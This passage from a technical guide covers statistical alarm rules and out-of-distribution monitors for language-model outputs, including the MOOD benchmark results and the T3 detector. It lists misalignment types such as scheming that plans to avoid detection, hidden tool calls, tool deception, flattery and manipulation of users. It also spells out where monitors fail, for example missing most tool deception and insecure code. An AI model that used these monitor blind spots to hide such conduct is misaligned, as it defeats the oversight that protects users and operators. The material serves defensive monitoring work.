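Tokens from one response are not independent, so false flags tend to cluster. Suppose they always come in runs of exactly five. If the per-token rate is still 0.1%, a run starts once in 5,000 tokens, and about 9.5% of 500-token responses contain one. Every response with a run has at least five flags, so a one-flag rule and a three-flag rule both trigger on 9.5% of acceptable responses. Without clustering, the one-flag rule would trigger on 39% and the three-flag rule on 1.4%. An operator who requires three flags therefore gets about 95,000 false alarms a day instead of 14,300.

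Differences between users can have a similar effect. Suppose 1% of acceptable responses are in a language that the reference set lacks, and 5% of their tokens exceed the threshold. These responses contain 25 flags on average. Requiring ten flags for an alarm would reduce the false-alarm rate to less than one in a billion if flags were independent, but the operator would still get about 10,000 false alarms a day from these users.

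The operator therefore has to use whole calibration responses to set the required number of flags. As with the highest token score, the operator records the largest value the count reaches in each response. This works for all the rules below.

### Seven rules on one sequence

In the following invented sequence of 12 scores, ordinary tokens average about 1, and a score above 4 is a flag. The sequence has a single spike at token 2 and a lasting rise from token 6:

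1, 6, 1, 0, 1, 3, 4, 4, 5, 3, 5, 5

Let x_t be the score at token t.

- **First crossing** raises an alarm at the first flag.
- **Cumulative count** raises an alarm at the third flag, however far apart the flags are.
- **Consecutive count** requires three flags in a row, and any unflagged token resets it to zero.
- **Moving average** takes the mean of the last four scores and raises an alarm when it exceeds 3.5.
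- **Leaky counter** adds 1 for each flag, subtracts 0.25 for each unflagged token without going below zero, and raises an alarm at 2.
- **Accumulated excess** adds up the amounts by which flagged scores exceed 4, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 4.
- **CUSUM**, short for cumulative sum, computes S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0. The allowance k is a value between the ordinary average and the level the operator wants to detect. Here k = 2, and the alarm comes when S_t reaches 5.

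The table shows each running value, with the value that triggers the alarm in bold. First crossing has no separate column because it triggers when the total number of flags reaches 1, which happens at token 2.

| Token | Score | Total flags | Flags in a row | Mean of last four | Leaky counter | Excess | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 |
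| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0.75 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | **5** |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 9 |
| 11 | 5 | **3** | 1 | 4.25 | 1.75 | **4** | 12 |
| 12 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | **2.75** | 5 | 15 |

CUSUM raises its alarm at token 8, before the rise produces any flags. The consecutive count never raises an alarm, because the score of 3 at token 10 resets it. These settings would give different false-alarm rates on ordinary text, so the order of the alarms doesn't show which rule is better.

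### What each rule catches and misses

First crossing is the fastest rule for detecting a single extreme token, and the only one of the seven that raises an alarm at the spike at token 2. It does not raise an alarm for scores below the threshold, however long they stay elevated. It is also the rule most prone to false alarms on odd but harmless words.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes how a single striking token can make a streaming probe trained to recognise harm flag an otherwise harmless exchange. Requiring several segments of the text to support the verdict improved recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55% over strong streaming probes.

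The cumulative count suits anomalies that recur at intervals, such as an unfamiliar term that returns in every paragraph. Because the count never resets, false flags add up in long responses. If each token in an acceptable response independently has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, 1.4% of 500-token responses reach three flags, compared with 32% of 2,000-token responses.

The consecutive count filters out isolated flags well. If false flags were independent, three in a row would occur in about one in two million 500-token responses. If they come in runs of five, the rate is again 9.5% of responses, so clustering hurts this rule the most. The rule also misses long anomalies broken up by ordinary tokens such as commas.

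The leaky counter can still reach its alarm threshold despite such gaps. With the settings above, it rises over time only if more than one token in five is a flag, so it detects dense bursts but not scattered flags. Accumulated excess gives more weight to extreme scores. A spike of 8 at token 2 would have triggered an alarm immediately, while a hundred flags at 4.01 would add up to only 1.

A moving average detects a lasting rise and dilutes a short one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) averages the scores of its harmful-content probes over a sliding window during training, so that only consistent evidence across consecutive tokens counts. In operation, it uses an exponential moving average, E_t = (1 − a)E_{t−1} + a·x_t, where x_t is the score at token t and a is between 0 and 1. This requires storing only one number instead of a whole window.

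CUSUM is the best fit for a moderate rise that starts at an unknown point. It adds each token's score minus k to a running sum, resets the sum to zero if it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches h. If scores settle at an average m above k, this takes roughly h/(m − k) tokens. With k = 2 and h = 5, a rise to 3 takes about five tokens to detect and a rise to 2.5 about ten. A rise to 1.8 may go unnoticed because the sum keeps falling back to zero. A single score of 7 triggers an alarm, so an operator who wants to ignore spikes should cap the scores first.

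### A robot monitor that warned too often

A score that separates good moments from bad ones very well can still give a noisy alarm. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) monitored OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They ran five simulated tasks 20 times each and recorded one activation per step. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced successful runs from 57 to 17 out of 100.

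They then trained a linear probe on layer 16 to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Because the probe was trained on labelled failures, it was not an OOD score. In failed runs with the rectangle, it separated the last 15 steps before failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. In failed runs where the camera image shifted instead, its AUROC was 0.689.

Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with undisturbed images. A warning began after two consecutive scores above the threshold, lasted three steps and was followed by a five-step pause. The undisturbed runs still produced an average of 3.32 warnings each, even though warnings were active during only 2.63% of steps.

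Clustering of the steps that exceed the threshold explains much of the high warning count. Three active steps per warning and an active share of 2.63% imply runs of about 380 steps. If 5% of steps exceeded the threshold independently, it would take 420 steps on average to get two in a row, and the rule would give about 0.9 warnings per run. The observed number is nearly four times as high.

Some of those warnings may have been justified, because 43 of the 100 undisturbed runs failed. The robot also performed a dummy action during each warning, which could have changed what happened next. But Mahato and Ren calculated the threshold from the same runs in which they counted the warnings, and their training and test runs shared starting positions, so new situations could produce more warnings.

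A detector can rank failed responses above the others and still raise an alarm too late. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a probe on a language model separated failed responses from the others with an AUROC of 1.0 but gave an early warning in only 11 of 24 failures. An adapted probe at a later layer gave an early warning in all 24. AUROC for whole responses depends on which responses score highest, so a score that rises only after the damage has begun can still produce a perfect AUROC.

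### A probe inside the generation loop

*Stop Early, Spend Less* (Shu, Li and Xue, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of counting rules for language models. Its probe recognises unsafe content, so the counting rules may carry over to OOD scores, but the error rates may not. The probe is a small two-layer network that scores each token using the layer 21 activations of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A separate guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, labelled the training data as safe or unsafe.

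The monitor first combines the token scores so far into one running score, such as the latest score, an exponential moving average or the highest score in a recent window. A trigger then determines whether to stop the response. The five triggers are first crossing, cumulative count, consecutive count, leaky counter and accumulated excess.

An optional warm-up applies a higher threshold to the first tokens, because the opening of the model's reasoning can cause false alarms. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), whose method also detects harm from activations, explains that early reasoning may repeat a sensitive question from the user even if the answer will be harmless. An OOD monitor may also need a higher threshold for the first tokens when a model begins by restating an unusual request.

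Shu and colleagues chose the settings by recording every token score once and replaying the recordings through about 20,000 combinations. They kept the combination with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The replay takes less than a minute because the model doesn't have to run again. An operator with stored OOD scores could choose settings the same way.

With a limit of 1,024 tokens per response and a check at every second token, the best F1 was 0.899 on Zhuyi, a Chinese safety dataset that the team also used for training. It was 0.792 on CSSBench, a set of Chinese prompts designed to evade safety measures, and 0.750 on BeaverTails, an English dataset. Each figure comes from the best settings found in a large search, so settings chosen in advance would probably do worse. The figures also measure agreement with the guard model, which can itself be wrong.

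On Zhuyi, the monitor interrupted about 92% of unsafe responses within the first 20% of their tokens. If all unsafe responses were equally long, that would save at least 74% of the tokens spent on them. The remaining 8% were mostly responses that disguised forbidden words with look-alike characters or similar-sounding syllables, where the unsafe content became clear only near the end. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks the text sentence by sentence and doesn't use activations, saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe response, depending on the benchmark.

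Checking less often is cheaper, up to a point. Shu and colleagues searched for new settings at each interval:

| Tokens between checks | Effect |
|---|---|
| 2 | F1 within 1 point of checking every token |
| 5 | F1 lower by 1.8 to 6.4 points than at an interval of 2 |
| 20 | F1 lower by at least 10 points |
| 100 | Recall of 0.19 to 0.27, precision of at least 0.70 |

Unsafe passages were typically 10 to 100 tokens long, so a check every 100 tokens misses many of them. Checking every second token roughly halved false positives on two of the three datasets. Each check took at most 0.6 milliseconds, so speed is not a strong reason to skip tokens.

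The recommendation for deployment is to take the highest score in a window of ten, check every second token with no warm-up, and raise the alarm at a cumulative count of 20 values above the threshold. If the window covers ten checks, two well-separated spikes are enough to reach 20, because each spike stays in the window for ten checks and adds ten to the count. The alarm can't come sooner than 38 tokens after the first crossing, which matters if the service shows text immediately.

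This recommendation differs from their result on finished responses, where the highest single token score gave the best F1. Averaging the top three scores or taking the maximum of the last 20 tokens came within 0.005 of that F1. The 90th percentile did badly on long responses, since an unsafe passage that makes up less than a tenth of the text barely affects it. The single maximum's high F1 is consistent with the findings on keyword-driven false alarms, because F1 doesn't hold the false-positive rate at a low level such as 1%.

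The probe looks less reliable when tested against human labels. On 500 safe and 500 unsafe BeaverTails examples, it had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.35 at its default threshold, which implies false alarms on about 2.6% of safe responses. A threshold tuned to the task raised recall to 0.79 but lowered precision to 0.80, which implies false alarms on about 20%. The hypothetical service would have about 26,000 false alarms a day at the first threshold and nearly 200,000 at the second.

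### E-processes

A monitor that checks a response after every token has 500 chances to be wrong about a 500-token response. A statistical test designed for a single look will raise too many false alarms if the operator applies it at every token and acts the first time it gives a positive result. An e-process avoids this problem. It is a running value M_t that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 on ordinary responses at whatever point the operator stops. Ville's inequality then limits the false-alarm rate:

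P(M_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, let α = 1% and suppose the operator stops as soon as M_t reaches 100. If that happened for more than 1% of ordinary responses, the expected value at stopping would exceed 0.01 × 100 = 1, but by definition it is at most 1. This holds however often the operator looks and however long the response becomes.

The running value E in the earlier test for changed traffic is an e-process over responses. The same construction gives a running value M over the tokens of a response. Suppose ordinary text has a flag rate of at most 0.1%, and we want to detect a rate of 1%. Each flagged token multiplies M by 1%/0.1% = 10, and each unflagged token multiplies it by 0.99/0.999 = 0.991. If the ordinary rate is exactly 0.1%, the average factor is 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1, so M does not grow on average over ordinary text.

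With α = 1%, this is a counting rule that requires more flags as the response gets longer. It raises an alarm if the third flag comes by token 257 or the fourth by token 512. The ordinary cumulative count doesn't adjust for length, which is why it does so badly on long responses.

The guarantee requires the chance of a flag to be at most 0.1% at every token, given all the tokens before it. Clustered flags break this condition. If false flags come in runs of five, a second flag is almost certain after the first, and each run multiplies M by 100,000. The false-alarm rate is then 9.5% instead of the guaranteed 1%. The e-process's protection against repeated checking therefore depends on an accurate model of ordinary text.

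It can also be slow when an anomaly starts late. After 400 unflagged tokens, M has fallen to 0.027, and it takes four flags in quick succession to raise it to 100. CUSUM would react faster because earlier ordinary text doesn't count against a later anomaly. But CUSUM has no limit on false alarms that holds for every response length, since chance alone will produce a false alarm on a long enough ordinary response.

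*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes a compromise in which the e-process is reset when the text changes and each new segment gets a smaller share of the permitted error δ. Segment j gets 6δ/(π²j²), so the shares add up to δ. With δ = 10%, the limit is about 16 in the first segment and 411 in the fifth, so every reset makes the next alarm harder to reach.

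Shihab and colleagues wanted to stop a model once it had generated enough information for an answer. Their score compares the model's token probabilities with those of a deliberately weakened version. They had to estimate the score's mean and variance during generation, so the error guarantee may not hold. On school mathematics problems with a 10% target, 12.4% of stops were premature with the plain estimates and 8.3% after they inflated the estimates as a safety margin. They also prove that waiting for the end of a sentence after the limit is reached doesn't weaken the guarantee, so a service can avoid stopping mid-sentence.

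### A single threshold against a sequential test

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the simplest rule, which raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a calibrated threshold, with e-valuator, an earlier method based on e-processes. Most of the scores came from separate models trained to recognise errors or harm, so the results for OOD scores may differ.

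They calibrated the single threshold in two ways, one with a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets and a stricter one with a guarantee that holds for most individual sets.

E-valuator learns from labelled responses how likely a sequence of scores is among bad responses and among good ones, and uses the ratio as M_t:

M_t = p_bad(s₁, …, s_t) / p_good(s₁, …, s_t)

This handles dependence between steps because the ratio covers the whole history of scores. But it requires a trained classifier for every step and examples of bad responses, which an operator with only a reference set doesn't have. The "anytime" version raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α. The "PAC" version instead calibrates the threshold on the highest M_t in each good response, much as an operator would calibrate a threshold on the highest token score.

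The comparison covered three datasets. MATH contains mathematics problems, which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the time and Mistral-7B 26%. A separate model scored each step of the solution. FineHarm contains single exchanges, and a model trained on that dataset scored every token. Anthropic Red Teaming contains longer conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and Llama Guard scored them after each turn.

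| Dataset | False-alarm target | Recall | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | All methods met it, except e-valuator-anytime at 5% and 10% with Mistral | E-valuator-anytime highest at low targets; e-valuator-PAC and the stricter threshold about equal | Single threshold earlier, about halfway through the solution |
| FineHarm | All methods met it | Single threshold highest, close to 1 | Single threshold earlier |
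| Red Teaming | All methods met it | E-valuator-PAC highest; recall stayed below 0.8 | Single threshold earlier |

The simple rule had lower recall than the best method on the Red Teaming conversations. It also had lower recall on MATH at low false-alarm targets, although there the best method exceeded its target with Mistral. The simple rule's speed advantage may be overstated, because Schirmer and colleagues averaged the time to alarm only over the bad responses that each method caught. A method that also catches difficult cases late in the response will look slower, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones.

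The choice of score made a larger difference than the choice of rule. On Mistral's solutions, replacing the trained scorer with the lowest token probability in each step, which the model already computes, reduced recall from over 0.9 to around 0.5 at a false-alarm target of about 30%. The drop affected all four monitors.

The mathematics tests used false-alarm targets from 5% to 50%. Even 5% would mean about 50,000 false alarms a day in the hypothetical service, and the tests don't show which rule would do better at 1% or 0.1%. For an OOD monitor without labelled bad responses, a calibrated first crossing is the natural starting point. CUSUM is worth adding if stored scores show long, moderate rises that never cross the threshold.

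## Logging without acting: what the flags catch and how many need review

In monitor-only mode, an alarm creates a log entry and the user receives the response unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 1% per response, the hypothetical service would produce about 10,000 entries a day, nearly all for harmless text.

### What a log entry contains

A reviewer may open an entry weeks after the alarm, when the operator has changed the model or the threshold, so the entry has to record the settings in use at the time as well as the score. This invented example shows the main fields.

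| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Response and time | No. 48213, 14:02 | Finding the conversation again |
| Model version | Build 12, 8-bit | Scores from different versions aren't comparable |
| Layer and token position | Layer 16, token 212 of 500 | Locating the flag and recording the length |
| Score and threshold | 5,310 against 5,020 | Seeing how far the score exceeded the threshold |
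| Threshold and reference-set versions | Threshold 7, set 4 | Telling new traffic from a changed setting |
| Surrounding text | Prompt and full response | Judging the content |
| Reviewer's verdict | Harmless but new: recipe in Swahili | Measuring precision and updating the reference set |

The verdict should record separately whether the text is unfamiliar and whether it is bad, which a form offering only "correct" and "false alarm" can't do. A harmless response is a candidate for the reference set if it is new, but a flag on a harmless response of an everyday kind suggests a fault in the score or the threshold.

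Reviewers need the whole conversation because the flagged token may not be the odd part. A strange sentence can, through attention, raise the scores of ordinary words that follow it. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, traced a text's high score to its source by removing one sentence at a time and rescoring the rest. If the score falls, the removed sentence had contributed to it. In a news article with pasted-in tweets, this method attributed the high score to the tweets. A response of 20 sentences needs 20 extra scoring passes, so the method is practical only for responses that someone will review.

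Storing all 500 million daily scores at two bytes each takes 1 gigabyte. Storing the activations would take about 4 terabytes, so it makes sense to keep only the flagged tokens' activations, which the operator can later score against a new reference set. The log should also include a random sample of responses without alarms, for comparison. The log contains users' conversations, so the operator should restrict access and set a deletion date.

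### Shifts that only the totals reveal

Suppose the service averages 10,400 alarms on Mondays, with a standard deviation of 300. (Independent alarms would give a standard deviation of about 100, but similar requests tend to arrive together.) One Monday, a new customer generates 2,000 responses, and half of them trigger alarms. Each of these responses looks odd but harmless on its own, but the daily total rises by about 980, more than three standard deviations.

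Counting flags by customer, language and model version makes a shift in the flag rate easier to find. For example, 2,000 responses might trigger 1,000 flags when the usual 1% rate would produce 20. A sudden fall also needs an explanation, because a model update may have lowered every score or the logging may have failed.

Traffic can also change without any score crossing the threshold, for example when a new kind of request forms a tight clump inside the ordinary range. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, discuss a test from 1986 by Schilling that can detect this. An operator could apply it as follows:

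1. Take one activation from each of 1,000 responses on a baseline day and 1,000 today, and pool them.
2. Find the k nearest neighbours of each activation in the pool.
3. Calculate the share of neighbours that come from the same day as the activation itself.

If nothing has changed, the share should be about one half. If a tenth of today's sample forms a separate clump, the share rises to about 0.526. To check whether such a rise could be chance, the operator can shuffle the day labels many times and recalculate. Ganguly and colleagues think the test takes too much computation to score each new batch of prompts, because it has to find all the neighbours again, but running it once a day is practical.

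### The MOOD benchmark

To estimate what an OOD monitor catches, researchers need failures that were not in its training data. Existing guard models were trained on so much safety data that such failures are hard to find. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a restricted dataset and built a benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), from failures they had left out of it.

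The restricted set contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. One language model wrote responses with a specified level of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful they were. Some of the monitors also trained on 533,620 general examples of following instructions. The seven excluded failure types are:

- **Jailbreaks:** the user gets around the model's safety training.
- **Deception about tools:** the assistant claims that a failed or non-existent software function worked.
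- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly performs an action, such as e-mailing the user's data to someone.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security flaws.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning describes a harmful plan and how to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly pushes the user towards self-damaging behaviour.

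Feng and colleagues used a language model to search the training data for these failures. It usually found them in less than 1% of conversations, although the figure reached 7.8% for controlling behaviour. They attribute most of the matches to errors by the model.

They tested four types of OOD detector. An ensemble takes the highest score from five guard models, in the hope that they disagree about unfamiliar text. Perplexity is high when a language model trained on safe conversations assigns low probabilities to the tokens. The third detector uses the Mahalanobis distance of an activation, and the fourth asks an instruction-tuned model how certain it is about a conversation's safety. To combine a guard model with a detector, they added the scores:

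S = S_guard + λ · S_OOD

They chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce recall on familiar types of unsafe conversation. The threshold flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations. The table gives recall at that threshold for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The average for the seven new types is recalculated from the published figures.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
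|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| **Average of the seven new types** | **31.3%** | **36.3%** | **38.1%** | **39.2%** |
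| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Published average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that recall rises from 39% to 45%, but these averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which every version catches about nine times in ten. On the seven new types alone, recall rises from 31% to 39%. The improvement is uneven, and every version misses more than 90% of both kinds of tool deception and nearly all insecure code. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so a short anomaly, such as one false claim about a tool, barely affects it.

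The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model, with a published average of 37.1%, because its five members gave very similar scores. Adding the instruction-tuned model's certainty to the guard score gave 41.2%.

The Mahalanobis result also depends on which activations the detector uses. The 44.8% came from the guard model's activations at the last token of the conversation. When Feng and colleagues used a pretrained model without safety training, the average was 39.3% to 40.0%, barely above the guard model alone. A chat model's activations might do better than a pretrained model's, but an operator can't assume they would work as well as the guard model's.

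Larger guard models also caught more, but a small monitor with OOD scores could match a much larger model without them. A monitor with 1.5 billion parameters and both OOD scores averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard model with 32 billion parameters and no OOD score.

The detectors differed far more in how often they flagged harmless Swahili conversations than in their recall. The guard model alone flagged none. Adding the Mahalanobis score raised the rate to the 98.4% reported earlier, while adding perplexity instead raised it to only 10.9% and gave most of the same gain in recall. The version that used the instruction-tuned model's certainty flagged 1.1%. If 1% of the hypothetical service's acceptable responses were in Swahili, the Mahalanobis version would add about 9,800 false alarms a day and the perplexity version about 1,100.

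### Trust the Typical

Ganguly and colleagues presented a system called T3 at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They report that it achieves much higher recall than MOOD without using any harmful examples. T3 processes the prompt or the response with three separate encoders, models that turn a text into one vector, and doesn't read the activations of the model that answers the user.

For each encoder, T3 computes four numbers. Two measure whether the new text is as close to reference texts as those texts are to one another. The other two measure how many reference texts are closer to the new text than its k nearest neighbours among the other new texts are. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around ordinary examples, turns the 12 numbers into an anomaly score.

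The table shows how many safe prompts T3 flags at a threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones. The last column applies these rates to the hypothetical service.

| Harmful test set | False-positive rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2.0% | 20,000 |
| Davidson (hateful and offensive tweets) | 3.5% | 35,000 |
| Civil Comments (toxic online comments) | 17.2% | 172,000 |
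| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 17.3% | 173,000 |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 453,000 |
| XSTest (short, plainly worded questions) | 87.6% | 875,000 |

In the tests with tweets and comments, the safe examples were mostly instructions and questions for assistants, so T3 could score well partly by detecting tweets. The results on XSTest, where the harmful texts are also questions, fit that explanation. Harmless tweets would have been a better comparison.

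Ganguly and colleagues claim in their abstract that T3 produces up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models. On the Davidson tweets, they compare T3's false-positive rate of 3.5% with 61.7% for the guard model DuoGuard. But Perspective API, Google's service for scoring toxic comments, had a rate of 10.7% on the same tweets, only about three times T3's. On Civil Comments, Perspective API's rate was 14.1%, which was better than T3's. Some guard models have a rate of 100% in the tables because they output only "safe" or "unsafe", so a model that catches fewer than 95% of harmful prompts can reach 95% only by flagging everything.

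T3 can give the same prompt a different score when it is processed with different prompts, which is a problem for live use. A batch of 32 live requests is very different from a benchmark with thousands of harmful prompts. When T3 used only the two numbers that don't depend on other new texts, its false-positive rate was 21% to 35% on four test sets, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% for the full method. An operator should therefore test T3 with realistic batches before relying on the lower figures.

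### The computing cost of the check

T3 ran inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and checked the text about every 20 tokens. Generating responses to 500 prompts took 6.44 seconds with T3 and 6.34 without it, an overhead of 1.5%. For 5,000 prompts, the times were 40.29 and 38.01 seconds, an overhead of 6.0%, which the abstract gives as "less than 6%".

The served model in this test was OPT-125M, which is smaller than any of the three encoders. It generates text quickly, which leaves little time for the checks, so the relative overhead might be lower with a larger model. But the low overhead relies on running the encoders while the graphics processor would otherwise be idle, and a busy server has less idle time.

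An activation monitor avoids the encoders because the served model has already computed the vector. The cost then depends on the score. These estimates compare the number of multiplications per token with the roughly 8 billion that Llama 8B itself needs:

| Score at one layer | Multiplications per token | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 17 million | 0.2% |
| Reconstruction by an SAE with 65,536 features | About 270 million | 3% |
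| Exact nearest-neighbour search, one million references | 4.1 billion | 50% |

Delays depend on the hardware and on how much of the scoring runs during generation. An approximate search can compute the nearest-neighbour score with much less computation. In monitor-only mode, the operator can also save the activations briefly and score them on another machine, so that users don't wait.

### When a score measures length

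Some OOD scores seem accurate because harmful texts in the test data happen to be longer. Scores computed from attention weights are especially prone to this. When a model processes a token, it divides a total weight of 1 among that token and all earlier ones. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads that weight. With t tokens, entropy can't exceed log t, whatever the text is about. That limit is 2.3 for 10 tokens and 6.9 for 1,000.

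In *How Language Models Process Out-of-Distribution Inputs*, the first version of his paper on reversed anomaly scores, Saghir (2026) tested two published scores of this kind, CED and RAUQ. The strength of their correlation with text length ranged from 0.62 to 0.97. He then sorted the texts into ten length bands, kept equal numbers of ordinary and OOD texts in each, and recalculated the AUROC. Across four safety tasks, CED averaged 0.491 and RAUQ 0.511, both close to chance. He reports a similar drop for the confidence score of WildGuard, a guard model. Before the texts were matched by length, token count alone had an AUROC of 0.874 for jailbreaks, because the jailbreak prompts were about 3.2 times as long as the ordinary ones.

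Length can help identify attacks if attacks on a service tend to be long. But an activation monitor that only measures length adds nothing to a token count, and it will miss short attacks and flag long, harmless documents.

Text length has less of a built-in effect on distances between activations, because an activation has the same number of entries however long the text is, but these distances still need testing for length effects. Saghir computed a nearest-neighbour score before the first layer and another after the last. For jailbreaks, the two scores had similar AUROCs before length matching, 0.759 and 0.745. After matching, the early score's AUROC fell to 0.389 and the late score's only to 0.684.

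Likelihood has a related bias. Language models tend to assign higher likelihoods to shorter sentences regardless of their meaning, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*.

Length is unlikely to explain the whole gain on MOOD. Feng and colleagues found that their training and test conversations overlapped substantially in length and reading level, although this is weaker evidence than recall on matched samples. Saghir's results raise more doubt about T3. He tested seven separate embedding models, including some from the same families as T3's encoders. Their AUROC was 0.81 for separating spam from normal messages, but 0.10 to 0.48 for jailbreaks. This is a reason to repeat T3's tests at matched lengths, though it doesn't refute T3's results, because T3 uses a different score and different data.

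Saghir's own figures may also be unreliable, because he used 200 test examples per class and the AUROC of his Mahalanobis score for hateful tweets fell from 0.605 in this version to 0.444 in the later one. An operator can run the same check on the log by comparing the scores of bad and harmless responses of similar length.

### How many alarms need review

Suppose the monitor has a false-positive rate of 1% per response and a recall of 45%, as in the summary of MOOD. The daily figures for the hypothetical service are then:

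- False alarms: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- True alarms: 1,000 × 0.45 = 450
- Precision: 450 / (9,990 + 450) = 4.3%

Reviewers would read about 22 harmless responses for each bad one, and the monitor would miss 550 bad responses. At two minutes per alarm, review would take 348 hours, or about 44 people working eight-hour days. The flagged responses would still include far more bad ones than a random sample of the same size, which would contain about ten.

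Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of responses that are bad. It would be 31% if 1 response in 100 were bad, but 0.4% if 1 in 10,000 were. Precision measured on a test set in which half the examples are harmful is therefore a poor estimate of precision in a live service.

A looser threshold catches more bad responses, but each additional catch takes more reviews. The next table uses the recall that Feng and colleagues report in an appendix for a guard model with both OOD scores. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is 44.8% in the appendix and 45.7% in their main results.

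| False-positive rate | Recall | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 35.5% | 355 | 4,995 | 6.6% |
| 1% | 44.8% | 448 | 9,990 | 4.3% |
| 2% | 50.2% | 502 | 19,980 | 2.5% |

For each extra true alarm, going from 0.5% to 1% adds about 54 false ones, and going from 1% to 2% adds 185. At 0.5%, the OOD scores contribute little because the guard model alone already has a recall of 33.7%.

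A team that can review only 1,000 alarms a day should choose at least some of them at random. A random 1,000 would contain about 43 bad responses and give an unbiased estimate of precision. Reviewing only the highest-scoring alarms may find fewer bad responses, because the strangest text isn't necessarily the worst.

Recall is harder to measure from live traffic. The 550 missed responses are spread among nearly 990,000 that raised no alarm, so reviewers would have to read about 18,000 of those to find ten bad ones. Keeping a collection of known bad responses and running them through the monitor regularly is more practical.

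### Adding a second, slower check

A second model can screen the 10,440 alarms before people review them. If it kept a hypothetical 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, 405 true alarms and about 500 false ones would remain, raising precision from 4.3% to 45%. The review would take about 30 hours instead of 348 and need four people instead of 44. Overall recall would fall from 45% to 40.5%.

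The operator has to measure the 5% on responses that triggered the first alarm, because those responses were selected for being unusual and the second model may misclassify them too. If the second model kept 20% of the false alarms, about 2,000 would remain, and precision would be 17%.

Running the slow model only on alarms keeps its computing time manageable. In tests by Ganguly and colleagues, the guard model Llama Guard took about 84 milliseconds per response on an H200, a high-end graphics processor. At that speed, checking a day's 10,440 alarms takes about 15 minutes, compared with 23 hours for all one million responses.

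A guard model that recognises only familiar harms is a poor choice for the second check on OOD alarms, because it would dismiss many of the new failures that the OOD score is meant to find. In MOOD, the guard model alone caught none of the insecure code, so using it to confirm alarms would reduce recall for that type to zero. A model that reasons about the whole conversation may do better, and Ganguly and colleagues suggest pairing one with a fast OOD screen. Reviewers should still read a sample of the alarms it dismisses.

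### Updating the reference set

Once reviewers confirm that a group of alarms is harmless, the operator can add examples from that group to the reference set. In MOOD, adding 20 Swahili conversations removed most of the false alarms on Swahili, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

A calculation for the Mahalanobis distance shows why so few examples can matter. Suppose a reference set has n activations with a variance of 1 along some direction, and a new group lies far out in that direction. This adds D² to the group's squared score. If the operator adds m examples from the group, the variance along that direction rises to about 1 + (m/n)D², and the group's extra score falls to about

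D² / (1 + (m/n)D²)

With n = 20,000 and D² = 3,000, adding 20 examples reduces the extra score to 750, and adding 200 reduces it to 97. An extra 97 is barely noticeable because ordinary squared scores for vectors of 4,096 numbers vary by about that much.

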